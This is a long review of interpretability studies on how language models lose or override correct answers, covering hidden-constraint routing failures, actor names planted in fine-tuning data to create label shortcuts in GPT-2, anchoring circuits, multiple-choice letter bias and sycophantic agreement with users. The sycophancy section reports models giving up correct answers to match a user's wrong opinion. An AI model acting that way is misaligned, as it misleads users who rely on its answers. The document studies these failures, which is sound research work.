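If layers regularly revise each other's output, some revisions will replace a right answer with a wrong one. Looking only at the model's errors makes every such revision look like the work of a mechanism that overrides correct answers, so it is fairer to count revisions in both directions. For a given layer, let $b$ be the number of prompts on which the correct answer leads before the layer but not after it, and $c$ the number on which it leads after the layer but not before. A layer with $b$ well above $c$ is a better candidate for an override mechanism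 than one with $c$ well above $b$, which is useful on the whole and overwrites some correct answers as a side effect of making corrections elsewhere.

Venkatesh's readouts allow this count on a very small scale. In Llama-3.2-1B, the L14 feed-forward layer changes 12 to 8 for every tested list of eight or more apples. This makes the answer wrong for twelve apples and right for eight, so $b = c = 1$. In Llama-3.2-3B, L26 wrongly changes 10 to 14 for ten apples but correctly changes 6 to 7 for seven apples, so again $b = c = 1$. About half a dozen list lengths per model are too few to prove much, though L14 looks much more like a block that writes a default number than one that suppresses a count.

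The number that leads in earlier layers must also change with the correct count. If "10" leads before L26 only for ten apples, "11" only for eleven, and so on, the model has plausibly worked out the count by then. A number that leads regardless of the correct count is only a default, even on prompts where it is right.

If override means that a cue defeats an available answer, the late component should behave differently when the cue is absent. L26 in Llama-3.2-3B is the most promising case. With the number of apples held at ten, it favours the wrong count when spaces separate the words and the right count when commas do. But the format also changes the input to L26, so L26 may only be responding to a switch in an earlier layer. Patching each earlier component's contribution to L26's input from the comma version into the space version, one at a time, could locate the switch.

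Removal experiments also need to measure the effect on correct answers. If deleting a component fixes 15% of the errors but breaks as many correct answers, it has only moved the errors to other prompts. Chen and colleagues measured both effects when they blended earlier states back in, but did not report both for the deletions along $d$. In the arithmetic programs, blending corrected 39.6% of the overprocessed answers and broke 40% of the correct ones. For variable tracking, the figures were 67.3% and 4%, and this result is the strongest evidence so far that a usable answer had formed and then lost its influence.

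## The hidden-constraint failure tested inside two models

Late overwriting is not the only explanation on offer for the car-wash failure. Li, Krishnan and Padman, in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, argue that it is a routing failure, in which the model represents the hidden constraint but its decision barely depends on it. (The term has nothing to do with the router that assigns tokens to experts in some models.)

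The hidden-constraint failure was tested in Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B on 100 scenarios drawn from HOB. Each scenario has an Active version, a Removed version and an Explicit version that states the constraint. The claim was split into four conditions, each with its own measure.

| Condition | Measure | Threshold | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Accuracy of a probe that separates Active from Removed prompts | at least 0.80 | 0.945 (layer 27) | 0.880 (layer 20) |
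| Symmetry | Difference in the probe's accuracy between the two kinds of prompt | at most 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Routing | Rank correlation between the probe's score and the model's preference for the correct answer | at least 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair | Shift towards the correct answer after patching from the Explicit prompt, in nats | beyond noise of about 3 | +6.38 | −0.07 |

Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B both meet the first two conditions and fail the third, and only Qwen3-14B meets the fourth. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the constraint can influence Qwen3-14B's answer but usually has little effect, and they call GPT-OSS-20B a "textbook routing failure".

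Such a failure is possible in principle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can hold leftover information that later computation never uses. Whether the four tests show this failure in the two models depends on what each test measures.

### What the probe detects

In Qwen3-14B, the probe classified 189 of 200 prompts correctly (94.5%). Li, Krishnan and Padman always tested it on scenarios that were not in its training data, so it can't have memorised their vocabulary. It could still have learned wording that recurs across scenarios.

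HOB's loosely matched pairs easily allow this. In one pair quoted by Li and colleagues, the Active version is about getting a car washed before a road trip, and the Removed version is about picking up a gift card "for my friend's birthday". A probe could separate many of these prompts by detecting small purchases and pick-ups, without any representation of what has to be at the destination. A classifier trained only on the words would show how much of the 94.5% this explains.

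The layer-by-layer accuracies suggest that wording explains much of the probe's accuracy. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe reached 82% at layer 2 and 87.5% at layer 4, half a point below its peak. The model had probably not computed by layer 4 that an errand requires the car, but differences in wording would already be available there. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy was 81.5% at layer 4 and then rose slowly to 94.5% at layer 27. That later rise is more likely to reflect something the model computed. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) also probed Qwen3-14B at the last input token and attributes its probes' success to task format.

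The symmetry test adds little evidence that the model encodes the constraint. Li, Krishnan and Padman take the probe's similar accuracy on Active and Removed prompts as evidence that the model encodes the constraint equally well in both. But a classifier trained on equal numbers of two classes often makes similar numbers of errors on each, whatever feature it uses, so a probe that detected gift cards could also pass this test.

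### The correlation with the answer

The last two conditions use $G$, the logit difference between the correct and the incorrect answer at the last prompt position. $G$ is measured in *nats*, and each additional nat multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the incorrect one by $e$, about 2.7.

The routing condition compares $G$ with the probe's score from prompt to prompt. A model that used the constraint perfectly could still have a low correlation between the two, so a low correlation doesn't establish that the model isn't using what the probe detects. For example, if a model preferred "drive" by about 3 nats on every Active prompt and "walk" by about 3 nats on every Removed prompt, $G$ would be about +3 on all of them. The probe's score would be high on Active prompts and low on Removed ones, so its correlation with $G$ across both kinds of prompt would be close to zero.

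This objection assumes that $G$ always points towards the correct answer for the prompt. That seems right, since Li, Krishnan and Padman describe a fall in $G$ on Removed prompts as harm. Comparing only Active prompts wouldn't solve the problem, because the constraint applies to all of them and the remaining differences in the probe's score could come mostly from wording. Measuring the preference for the cautious answer on both Active and Removed prompts would be more informative, although even a high correlation wouldn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found.

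The threshold result is also less clear than the paper suggests. Li, Krishnan and Padman say the highest correlation at any layer is below 0.30 in both models, but they report 0.302 for GPT-OSS-20B.

### Patching Qwen3-14B

In the repair test for the car-wash question, the donor prompt would include the fact that the car has to be at the car wash. The patch copies a vector of 5,120 numbers, the donor's residual stream at layer 27 and the last position, into a run on the original question. The remaining blocks, about a third of the network, then run as usual, and their attention heads can still attend to the other tokens of the original question.

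Over the 100 scenarios, the average $G$ on Active prompts rose from +1.40 to +7.78. This corresponds to the odds in favour of the correct answer rising from about 4:1 to about 2,400:1.

The average was already positive before the patch, so part of the shift may have strengthened answers that were already right. It doesn't show how many wrong answers became right. The average shift might not even be enough for the original failure. In the distance experiments by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-14B preferred walking to the car wash by 12.0 nats, nearly twice the shift that the patch produced. (They scored the answer after an added "Final:", so the two scales may not match exactly.)

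Because the patch replaces the whole vector, it may carry over a preference for "drive" that the model had already formed on the donor prompt. Similarly, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), copying the last token's state after about layer 10 of one model usually transferred the donor's emotion label.

The Removed prompts were meant to show that the repair is selective. Patching the same donor vectors into them lowered $G$ only from +1.66 to +0.82, so on average the model still preferred the answer that is correct without the constraint. Li, Krishnan and Padman count this as a clean result, but it is puzzling, because a vector that carried either "the car has to be there" or the decision to drive should have pushed the answer to the gift-card question towards driving.

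One possible explanation is that the layers after layer 27 compare the transplanted information with the errand described at earlier positions. In that case, Qwen3-14B has a working route from the errand to the answer even in its late layers, which is hard to reconcile with a general routing failure. Another possible explanation is that large shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average. The results for individual scenarios would help decide between these explanations.

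Even a perfect repair wouldn't show that the failure was in routing. According to the knowledge condition, the Active prompt's state already contains the constraint, yet replacing it with the Explicit prompt's state made a large difference. The Explicit state must therefore contain something that the Active state lacked or held only weakly. It could be the requirement itself, which the model may never have inferred from the errand. That would explain the repair at least as well as the constraint being present but unused.

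Editing only the component along the probe's direction would test the claim more directly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did something similar by splitting activations into separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output far more often than removing features that mattered only to the probe, although removing the probe-only features did change the probe's reading.

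Using a donor from an errand with different answer words, such as the trip to the dock, would help to separate the constraint from the decision. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used a design like this, copying states from a sentiment task into multiple-choice questions. After a patch in the early layers, the model still chose among the options of the question it was answering. The researchers expected late patches to make it choose among the sentiment task's options instead.

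### The missing effect in GPT-OSS-20B

In GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure changed $G$ by −0.07 on Active prompts and +0.03 on Removed prompts. Li, Krishnan and Padman infer that the decision doesn't depend on the constraint direction the probe found.

But GPT-OSS-20B can use the constraint. When the prompt states it, the model's accuracy rises from 76.5% to 94.1%, nearly the same as Qwen3-14B's rise from 76.2% to 94.4%. The stated constraint must therefore reach the answer by some route, and it is unclear why a patch at layer 20 of 24 doesn't capture it.

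A patch this late should normally have a large effect because only about four blocks remain. If the Explicit prompt had produced a much higher $G$ at the last position, copying that position's state should have carried over most of the increase. The simplest explanation is that the Explicit prompt hadn't raised $G$ much at that position. Checking $G$ on the unpatched Explicit prompts would test this.

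The other unpatched values support this explanation. GPT-OSS-20B's average $G$ was +0.49 on Active prompts and +0.05 on Removed ones, or odds of 1.6 to 1 and 1.05 to 1. These odds at the last prompt position are close to even, yet the model's full replies were correct on 76.5% of Active prompts and 86.8% of Removed ones. The model therefore probably computes its answer later, while generating the reply.

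This would be natural for a model designed to reason before it answers. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes adjustable reasoning levels. As the model writes, each new token can attend to the stated constraint in the cached prompt without relying on the last prompt position. The patching experiment would not detect this, because it measures the answer before the model has written anything.

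In Qwen3-14B, the last prompt position comes just before the reasoning when thinking mode is on, as in GPT-OSS-20B, but just before the answer when it is off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that switching off Qwen3's thinking mode adds an empty thinking block to the prompt, and that the model is trained to answer directly after it. Patching the last prompt position in both models therefore may not test the same stage of the decision.

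It is also possible that the last four blocks of GPT-OSS-20B retrieve the constraint from earlier positions. According to the model card, its attention layers alternate between a window of 128 tokens and the full context, so two of the four can attend to any part of the prompt. After the patch, those layers would still be attending to an Active prompt in which the constraint is unstated.

Patching other positions and layers would help to distinguish these possibilities. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped activations between a base language model and a fine-tuned version of it, and the results depended on both position and layer. From layer 14 onward, swapping the states at a text's tokens had no effect, and the positions after the text carried the whole difference between the models. In one of the two model families examined, the states at the text's tokens did contribute at earlier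 layers, which a test at one late layer would have missed.

Li, Krishnan and Padman chose layer 20 for its probe accuracy, which is a poor guide to where a patch will work. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. In the final layers, the count was easy to decode from the parts of the image containing objects, but patching those parts didn't change the answer. Patching them in the middle layers did change it, even though the count was hard to decode there. Probe accuracy also gave no reason to prefer layer 20 to layer 7, where the probe did equally well. Patching at layer 7 would have left 17 blocks to use the information instead of four.

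They acknowledge that patching several layers together might repair GPT-OSS-20B. Routing failure is still a reasonable hypothesis for this model, but finding no effect at one position and one layer is weak evidence for it.

### Prompts and reasoning budgets

On average across ten models, the four prompts from the CORE-100 experiments raised accuracy on Active scenarios by 1 to 4 points and lowered it on Removed scenarios by 42 to 48 points. This suggests that prompting makes models apply constraints almost everywhere.

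The validated pairs in CORE-100 don't show anything like this. The table gives the loss of accuracy on Removed prompts, in percentage points, for the four models both studies tested with these prompts. A negative number means accuracy improved. Li, Krishnan and Padman used a language model to grade the replies, while Li and colleagues used a program to extract the chosen option.

| Model | Step by step, judge | Step by step, program | List conditions, judge | List conditions, program | Break into steps, judge | Break into steps, program |
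|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.4 | 1.3 | 35.1 | −2.7 | 35.4 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.9 | 1.3 | 53.4 | 3.6 | 56.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 | 0.3 | 44.7 | 4.9 | 48.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 | −0.5 | 54.4 | −1.3 | 59.6 | 0.2 |

CORE-100's format puts the choice on the first line, which could account for part of this. But it can't explain the result for DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers regardless of the format.

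The reasoning-budget sweep points to a problem with the grading. Li, Krishnan and Padman gave Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 nominal budgets of 256 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy stayed between 78% and 89% on Active prompts but never exceeded 22% on Removed prompts, where it had been 60–79% in the original test. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes models over-apply constraints, and that the amount of reasoning hardly matters.

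DeepSeek R1 has no budget setting, so the budget number it was given had no effect. Its accuracy stayed about the same on Active prompts (83–86%, against 85.0% before) but fell from 76.4% to 17–20% on Removed prompts. Since its reasoning settings hadn't changed, the drop must have another cause, such as a different prompt or different grading.

A judge given the wrong constraint would produce this pattern, as happened in the grading experiment on CORE-100. If the judge in the prompting and budget trials received the Active version's constraint for Removed prompts too, most of the apparent harm could be an artefact. The original test can't have had this problem to the same degree, because GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.2% on its Removed prompts. Nobody has confirmed that the grading changed between the two sets of trials. Regrading the saved replies with a judge that isn't given the constraint would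 settle whether the harm is an artefact.

The budget results also include an impossible figure, an accuracy of −2% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Removed prompts at the largest budget. The finding that the budget makes no difference partly reflects limits on how the budget could be set. The setting had no effect on DeepSeek R1, a 256-token budget for Claude was raised to its minimum of 1,024, and GPT-5.4 offered only three levels of effort.

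Li, Krishnan and Padman argue that the prompts do harm because a model that mentions the hidden constraint then follows it whether or not it applies. The prompts raised the share of replies that mention the constraint from 30–50% to 84–96%. But their detector counts a mention whenever the reply shares two content words with a description of the constraint. If the description is "the car must be at the car wash", a reply about a gift card could count as a mention just by naming the car wash. Asking for steps or conditions also makes replies longer, and longer replies will contain more matching words by chance.

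### Why GPT-5.4 looks balanced here

Li, Krishnan and Padman sort models by the difference between their accuracy on Active and Removed prompts, and call a model balanced if the two are within 10 points. In the original test, GPT-5.4 scored 82.2% and 79.2%, so it counts as balanced. On CORE-100 its scores were 22 points apart, which makes it clearly over-activating.

GPT-5.4 told the two versions apart about equally well in both studies, with a selectivity of 0.614 on the first set (0.822 minus an over-activation rate of 0.208) and 0.610 on CORE-100. On CORE-100, however, more of its errors came from applying a constraint that wasn't there.

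In HOB, GPT-5.4 scored 81.1% on prompts about venues that don't offer the service and 74.2% on prompts about missing steps or closed time windows. In CORE-100 it scored 100% on both. The Active prompts in CORE-100 are probably easier for it because Li and colleagues removed scenarios with debatable answers, such as whether household bleach is suitable for a swimming pool.

The Removed prompts are probably harder because the edits are so small. HOB's rewrite replaces the whole errand, making it obvious that the car no longer needs washing. Changing "couch" to "lamp" leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, including whatever made the cautious answer seem appropriate. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different answer formats and grading methods, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

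GPT-OSS-120B changes category even more sharply. In the first study it missed 31% of the constraints that applied and applied 13% of those that didn't. On CORE-100 it missed 13% and wrongly applied 24%. Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest a different internal remedy for each category, but the category for these two models depends on which set of scenarios they answered.

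## Attention heads that carry a surface cue to the answer

The patches in the hidden-constraint experiments copied the whole residual stream at one position, so they couldn't single out individual attention heads. Studies of simpler cues come closer to doing so. They trace the effects of an actor's name in a film review, an irrelevant number in front of a question, and the letters that label multiple-choice options.

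A component that links the cue to the answer might detect the cue, move information about it to the last position, or raise the score of the shortcut answer. One head can do more than one of these, and high attention to the cue doesn't show which ones it does.

### Actor names planted in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted the cue in the training data themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to label film reviews "A" for negative or "B" for positive. In about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, they inserted one of two actors' names. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. (The choice of actors was arbitrary.)

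Averaged over four trained models, accuracy on new positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the negative actor, and accuracy on new negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the positive actor. The model could usually label the same review correctly with another name, so many of these errors are cases of answer override. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model mislabeled nearly every review whose sentiment conflicted with the planted name.

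Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the components responsible by path patching 200 positive reviews that contained the negative actor. They patched in activations from the same reviews with the actor's name replaced by a random name of the same gender and number of tokens. Head 11.2 had the largest direct effect on the label, followed by heads 10.10 and 10.6, and they call these three *label heads*. (The first number is the layer, counted from zero, so 11.2 is in the last of GPT-2's 12 layers.) No feed-forward layer had much direct effect. Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed harder towards a label.

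A second round of patching identified components that act through the label heads. The first feed-forward layer had the largest effect, and many later ones made smaller contributions. The results were similar whether the patches reached the label heads through their keys or their values. The early layers therefore affect both how much the heads attend to the name and what they copy from it.

This route accounts for much, but not all, of the effect. Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on reviews with random names and copied in only two sets of connections from runs with the negative actor: those from the first feed-forward layer to the label heads and those from the label heads to the output. The patch reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews and 69% of the accuracy gain on negative ones.

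Which heads carry the cue depends on the training run. Head 11.2 was among the top three for three of the four pairs of actors. Rarer cues involved more components, and at low frequencies the most important head responded similarly to planted and random names. A weak association that a model picks up from ordinary text may therefore be harder to trace to a few heads.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, found a similar route in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct without any fine-tuning of their own. They changed one word of the system prompt, for example from "good student" to "bad student", and studied multiple-choice questions on which the model's answer changed from right to wrong. Patching the first feed-forward layer at that word alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position, and attention heads in the middle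 layers passed the effect on. In both studies, the prompts differ only at the changed word, so some signal must start there. The patching also shows that later heads rely on the first feed-forward layer's output at that word.

### In what sense the label comes early

Eshuijs and colleagues describe the label heads as making premature decisions, before the model has processed the whole review. In one of their examples, "Excitedly I begin watching the movie starring Morgan Freeman but I dozed off immediately", the words about dozing off come after the name, so nothing the label heads copy from the name's position can reflect them. The prompt also explains what "A" and "B" mean only after the review, so a link between the name and a letter must come from fine-tuning.

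But the label heads act at the last position, in the final layers, where the model has access to the entire review. They push the residual stream towards one label, and other components can still outweigh that push. "Premature" therefore describes the information the heads copy better than it describes when the model determines its answer.

The patching results don't show whether the correct label was ahead before the label heads acted. If it was, these errors would count as late overwriting. Otherwise, the name's contribution outweighed the evidence from the rest of the review. A logit-lens reading just before layer 10 would help distinguish the two cases.

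### Head-based Token Attribution

Eshuijs and colleagues turned their findings into a method for detecting cues, *Head-based Token Attribution* (HTA). It works backwards from influential heads to the tokens they copy from:

1. Run the model once and compute each head's direct contribution to the logit difference between the two labels.
2. Keep the heads whose contribution exceeds a threshold in either direction.
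3. For each of these heads and each token, pass the token's residual stream through the head's value and output matrices and compute the logit difference of the result. This is what the head would contribute if it put all its attention on that token.
4. Multiply the result by the attention that the head actually puts on the token, and add up the products over the heads.

$$\mathrm{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(\ell,h)\in\mathcal{H}} a^{\ell,h}_{T,i}\;\mathrm{LD}\big(x_i^{\ell-1}\,W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\big)$$

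Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of heads kept in step 2, $a^{\ell,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention from the last position $T$ to token $i$, and $W_{VO}$ combines the value and output matrices.

Suppose a head puts 0.4 of its attention on an actor's surname and 0.5 on a full stop. If each token received all of the head's attention, the surname would contribute 5 towards "negative" and the full stop 0.2. Multiplying these contributions by the actual attention gives HTA scores of 2.0 for the surname and 0.1 for the full stop, although the full stop receives more attention.

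HTA separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME, an established method that reruns the model on many altered copies of the text. HTA also left a wider gap between their scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. In a review that ended with the rating "4/10", HTA gave the highest score to "10", where the rating becomes clear.

This last property can mislead. If the model has processed a sentence properly and collected its meaning at the closing full stop, HTA will give the full stop a high score, as Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge. A high score identifies the position from which a head copies label information, but that information may have come from earlier words.

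### Switching off the label heads

As a further test, Eshuijs and colleagues removed the heads with high contributions and measured accuracy again.

| Review | Name in the review | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Positive | Negative actor | 62.9 | 81.4 |
| Positive | Positive actor | 97.7 | 89.4 |
| Negative | Original | 72.5 | 73.1 |
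| Negative | Positive actor | 31.6 | 61.8 |
| Negative | Negative actor | 88.7 | 74.8 |

The average accuracy loss from a conflicting name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with their original names barely changed. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from the positive actor's name, which still lowers accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points. Other heads may carry this part of the effect or may have compensated for the missing ones.

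These results are some of the clearest evidence that a model can have a usable answer even when a shortcut overrides it. Without the label heads, the model classified positive reviews containing the negative actor's name almost as accurately as the original reviews. If the model had been relying only on the name, removing the heads would not have restored the correct label. But the cue was artificial, and fine-tuning on it may have produced an unusually separate set of heads.

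### An irrelevant number before the question

*Anchoring* is the tendency of estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied it with 100 estimation questions, each with nine answer options. For one question, the correct answer is 27 days, the low anchor is 15 and the high anchor is 49. Before the question, a sentence about a slot machine mentions one of the anchors. In the control prompt, a string of X's with the same number of tokens replaces the anchor.

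Both anchors are among the options, so the competition between the correct answer and the anchor is a logit difference between two letters:

$$m = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{anchor}}, \qquad \Delta m = m_{\text{anchored}} - m_{\text{control}}$$

A negative $\Delta m$ means that mentioning the anchor number made it more competitive. The average was negative in all four models, from −0.12 for low anchors in Llama-3.1-8B to −7.10 for high anchors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An anchor can become more competitive without becoming the model's answer, so many of these cases are not answer override.

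Part of the anchoring effect could come from heads that match a number in the option list to the same number earlier in the prompt, without any change in the model's estimate. Using anchors that are missing from the list would help to test this. Simple matching can't explain everything, because high anchors moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards the lower value, by 42% of the range, when only two options were available.

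Owusu and colleagues ranked the connections between components with EAP-IG, the refined form of attribution patching. They kept the top-ranked connections at their control values and took everything else from the anchored run. Averaged over circuits of all sizes, faithfulness (the fraction of the gap in $m$ recovered) was 0.92 to 0.97, compared with only 0.60 to 0.71 when they ranked whole heads and feed-forward layers with the same gradient method.

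Owusu and colleagues conclude that pathways describe anchoring better than isolated biased components do. Some advantage is expected because connections are a finer unit of selection. The averages also overstate how well small circuits perform, because they give most of their weight to circuits that keep a large part of the model. Random connections score about 0.25 even though they recover nothing at 5%.

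The results for circuits with 5% of the connections are more informative, though these circuits are still large. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.6 million connections by the usual count, so 5% is about 80,000. The table gives the faithfulness of each model's own circuit, the circuit found with the opposite anchor, and the circuit from the model's base or instruction-tuned counterpart.

| Model and anchor | Mean $\Delta m$ | Own circuit | Opposite anchor's circuit | Counterpart's circuit |
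|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, low | −1.28 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low | −3.69 | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low | −0.12 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, low | −0.78 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, high | −2.29 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, high | −7.10 | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, high | −0.31 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
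| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, high | −1.41 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

In the two base models, the circuits for low and high anchors are interchangeable. The results for the instruction-tuned models are less consistent. A value of 1.74 means the circuit moved the logit difference well past its control value, presumably because it left out components that work in the opposite direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit found with high anchors recovered the low-anchor gap better than the circuit found with low anchors did. Owusu and colleagues describe transfer between low and high anchors as strong, which is true of the averages but only partly so at 5%.

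Circuits transfer even less consistently between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, although these pairs share about 65% of their connections, nearly as much as the circuits for low and high anchors (66–71%). Overlap is therefore a poor predictor of whether one circuit can replace another.

The influential connections lie mostly in the middle and late layers of the Qwen models and in the earlier layers of the Llama models. Between 68% and 80% of the connections in the 5% circuits run from one attention head to another. Feed-forward layers also take part, since connections between them and heads are several times more common in these circuits than in the model as a whole. Owusu and colleagues don't assign roles to individual heads. Every prompt uses the same slot-machine sentence and answer format, so it is unclear whether the circuits would carry an anchor worded differently.

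### Letters and positions in multiple-choice questions

A model that chooses the last option too often may prefer either its letter or its position. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose D, the last of four options, for 22 of 50 questions. Results from a single ordering can't distinguish these explanations. In a separate set of questions, repeating each question with the answer texts moved between the letters and taking a majority vote corrected two answers. According to *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), ablations by Zheng and colleagues (2024) traced the preference to the letters rather than the order of the options.

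Position can also matter. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined where models put the correct answer when they write questions themselves. When the options had no letters, the models placed the correct answer first more often.

Research on these heads began when Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, finds the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*). They identified 32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward layers that supply 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter. When they copied the outputs of all 45 components from one prompt into another with a different correct letter, most of the model's performance on the first prompt carried over.

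The heads fall into rough groups. *Correct-letter heads* attend from the last position to the letter of the correct option and raise that letter's score. They depend on other heads that bring information from the text of that option to the last position. Patching the main example, head 18 in layer 24, changes where the correct-letter heads attend, so its effect is much larger than the head's direct contribution to the letters' scores.

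Other components favour particular letters. *Single-letter heads* attend mostly to one letter whichever option is correct, and most of the 13 feed-forward layers help only one or two letters. These components could plausibly produce a letter preference, but Lieberum and colleagues were studying correct answers and didn't test whether they cause errors.

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, looked for the source of GPT-2's preference for answer A in all four sizes of the model. They used only questions for which A was wrong. GPT-2 Medium still chose A for 82–97% of the questions in each of five datasets, and GPT-2 Large for 98–100%. The preference persisted when they filled the questions with random characters or words.

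They used the logit lens to compare each component's contribution to "A" with its contribution to the correct letter. In GPT-2 Small, heads 8.1 and 10.8 and the feed-forward layer at layer 9 favoured "A". The last one or two feed-forward layers in each model favoured the correct letter, but not by enough to reverse the preference for "A".

A few feed-forward neurons write fixed vectors that raise the score of "A". Several of these vectors also promote "a", "an" and "the", so components that normally help the model write articles may be boosting "A". The model would then be favoring the token rather than the first position, but A was always the first option, so these questions can't be used to separate the two.

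Li and Gao edited these vectors by subtracting the direction for "A" and adding eight times the direction for the correct letter, and they report accuracies close to 100% in many cases. GPT-2 Small reached 100% on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, which is implausible for a model of its size unless the edit supplied the answers. The result shows that the vectors can control the output, but not that the model would have answered correctly without its bias toward "A".

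Their test of the attention heads is more revealing because it usually failed to correct the model's wrong answers. For selected heads, they swapped the attention on "A" with the attention on the correct letter. In GPT-2 Medium, this corrected over 90% of the answers in a two-option version of the IOI task, but at most 28% in the other datasets. It had little effect in GPT-2 XL.

In newer models, attention appears to have more control over the chosen letter. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) identifies middle-layer heads in four model families that copy whichever option they attend to. The experiments concern misleading text, so they don't explain a consistent preference for one letter.

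### What the attention weights leave open

Attention heads and feed-forward layers play different roles in the three cases. In the film reviews, the first feed-forward layer does most to detect the name, and the label heads both move the information and write the label. The anchoring circuits show that the number's influence travels largely through attention, but they don't show which component detects the number or which one favours the matching option. With GPT-2's preference for "A", there is hardly any cue to detect, since the letter appears in every question. Feed-forward neurons write much of the answer directly, and the heads add to it.

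Attention weights alone couldn't have shown these differences. They measure how heavily a head weights each position, but not what it copies, how large the copied vector is, or how it affects later components. Lieberum and colleagues multiply the weights by the length of the value vectors, which corrects for size. HTA also accounts for how the copied content affects the labels. Neither measure captures indirect effects, through which head 18 in layer 24 of Chinchilla has most of its influence. A ranking by direct contribution therefore includes that head but underrates it.

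*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that models answer questions about images more accurately with option labels that draw more decisive attention. This correlation doesn't establish causation either. The more decisive attention could produce the better answers, or it could equally result from an earlier layer having identified the right option.

Even the list of heads can depend on details of how they are selected. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce a set of ten "bias heads" in a Qwen model. The procedure as described recovered three of them, and correcting only the reference layer recovered seven. A head's rank is therefore weak evidence of its role until someone intervenes on the head and checks whether the answer changes.

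Patching a head's attention pattern and its values separately gives the most specific information about how a cue acts through that head. If patching only the pattern changes the answer, the cue works by redirecting the head's attention. If patching only the values changes the answer, the cue works by changing what the head copies from the same place. In the car-wash question, a head that attends strongly to "50" could be passing on the distance, a preference for walking, or very little, and nobody has yet run this test to find out.

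## User opinions and false context against stored knowledge

Unlike an actor's name or a number on a slot machine, a user's opinion or a statement in a document the user supplies is often relevant to the right answer. A model that ignored both opinions and documents would be useless for many tasks. The errors here come from relying on a normally helpful cue when it is wrong.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user instead of answering accurately. In the form closest to answer override, a model that otherwise answers correctly gives up its correct answer because the user states a different one.

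### A late shift towards the user's answer

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. In one condition, they added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a randomly chosen wrong option. The models picked that option for 63.7% of questions on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

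This rate overstates answer override because it includes questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. Without any opinion in the prompt, a model with accuracy $a$ would still pick the user's option on $(1-a)/3$ of the questions, or about 11% for a model that is right two-thirds of the time.

Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer to find where the preference changes, rescaling the scores of the four answer letters so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 1. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores with and without the user's opinion are similar up to about layer 10 and separate between layers 16 and 19. The correct letter's score rises when the prompt leaves out the opinion. When the opinion is included, the score of the user's letter rises instead, and that letter becomes dominant at about layer 19.

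When the prompt includes the opinion, the readout never shows the correct letter with a strong lead that a later layer could remove. Wang and colleagues note this and say that the opinion prevents the factual preference from emerging, though their paper also describes the effect as an override of learned knowledge.

They also describe a second stage, in which the model's representations diverge. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. It stays near zero through the middle layers and rises sharply in the last ones, after the letter scores shift. But they computed it from the lens's output probabilities, so it is another measure of the predicted answer, not a separate measure of the representations. It may rise late only because the four letters receive little probability until the final layers, which the rescaled scores would hide.

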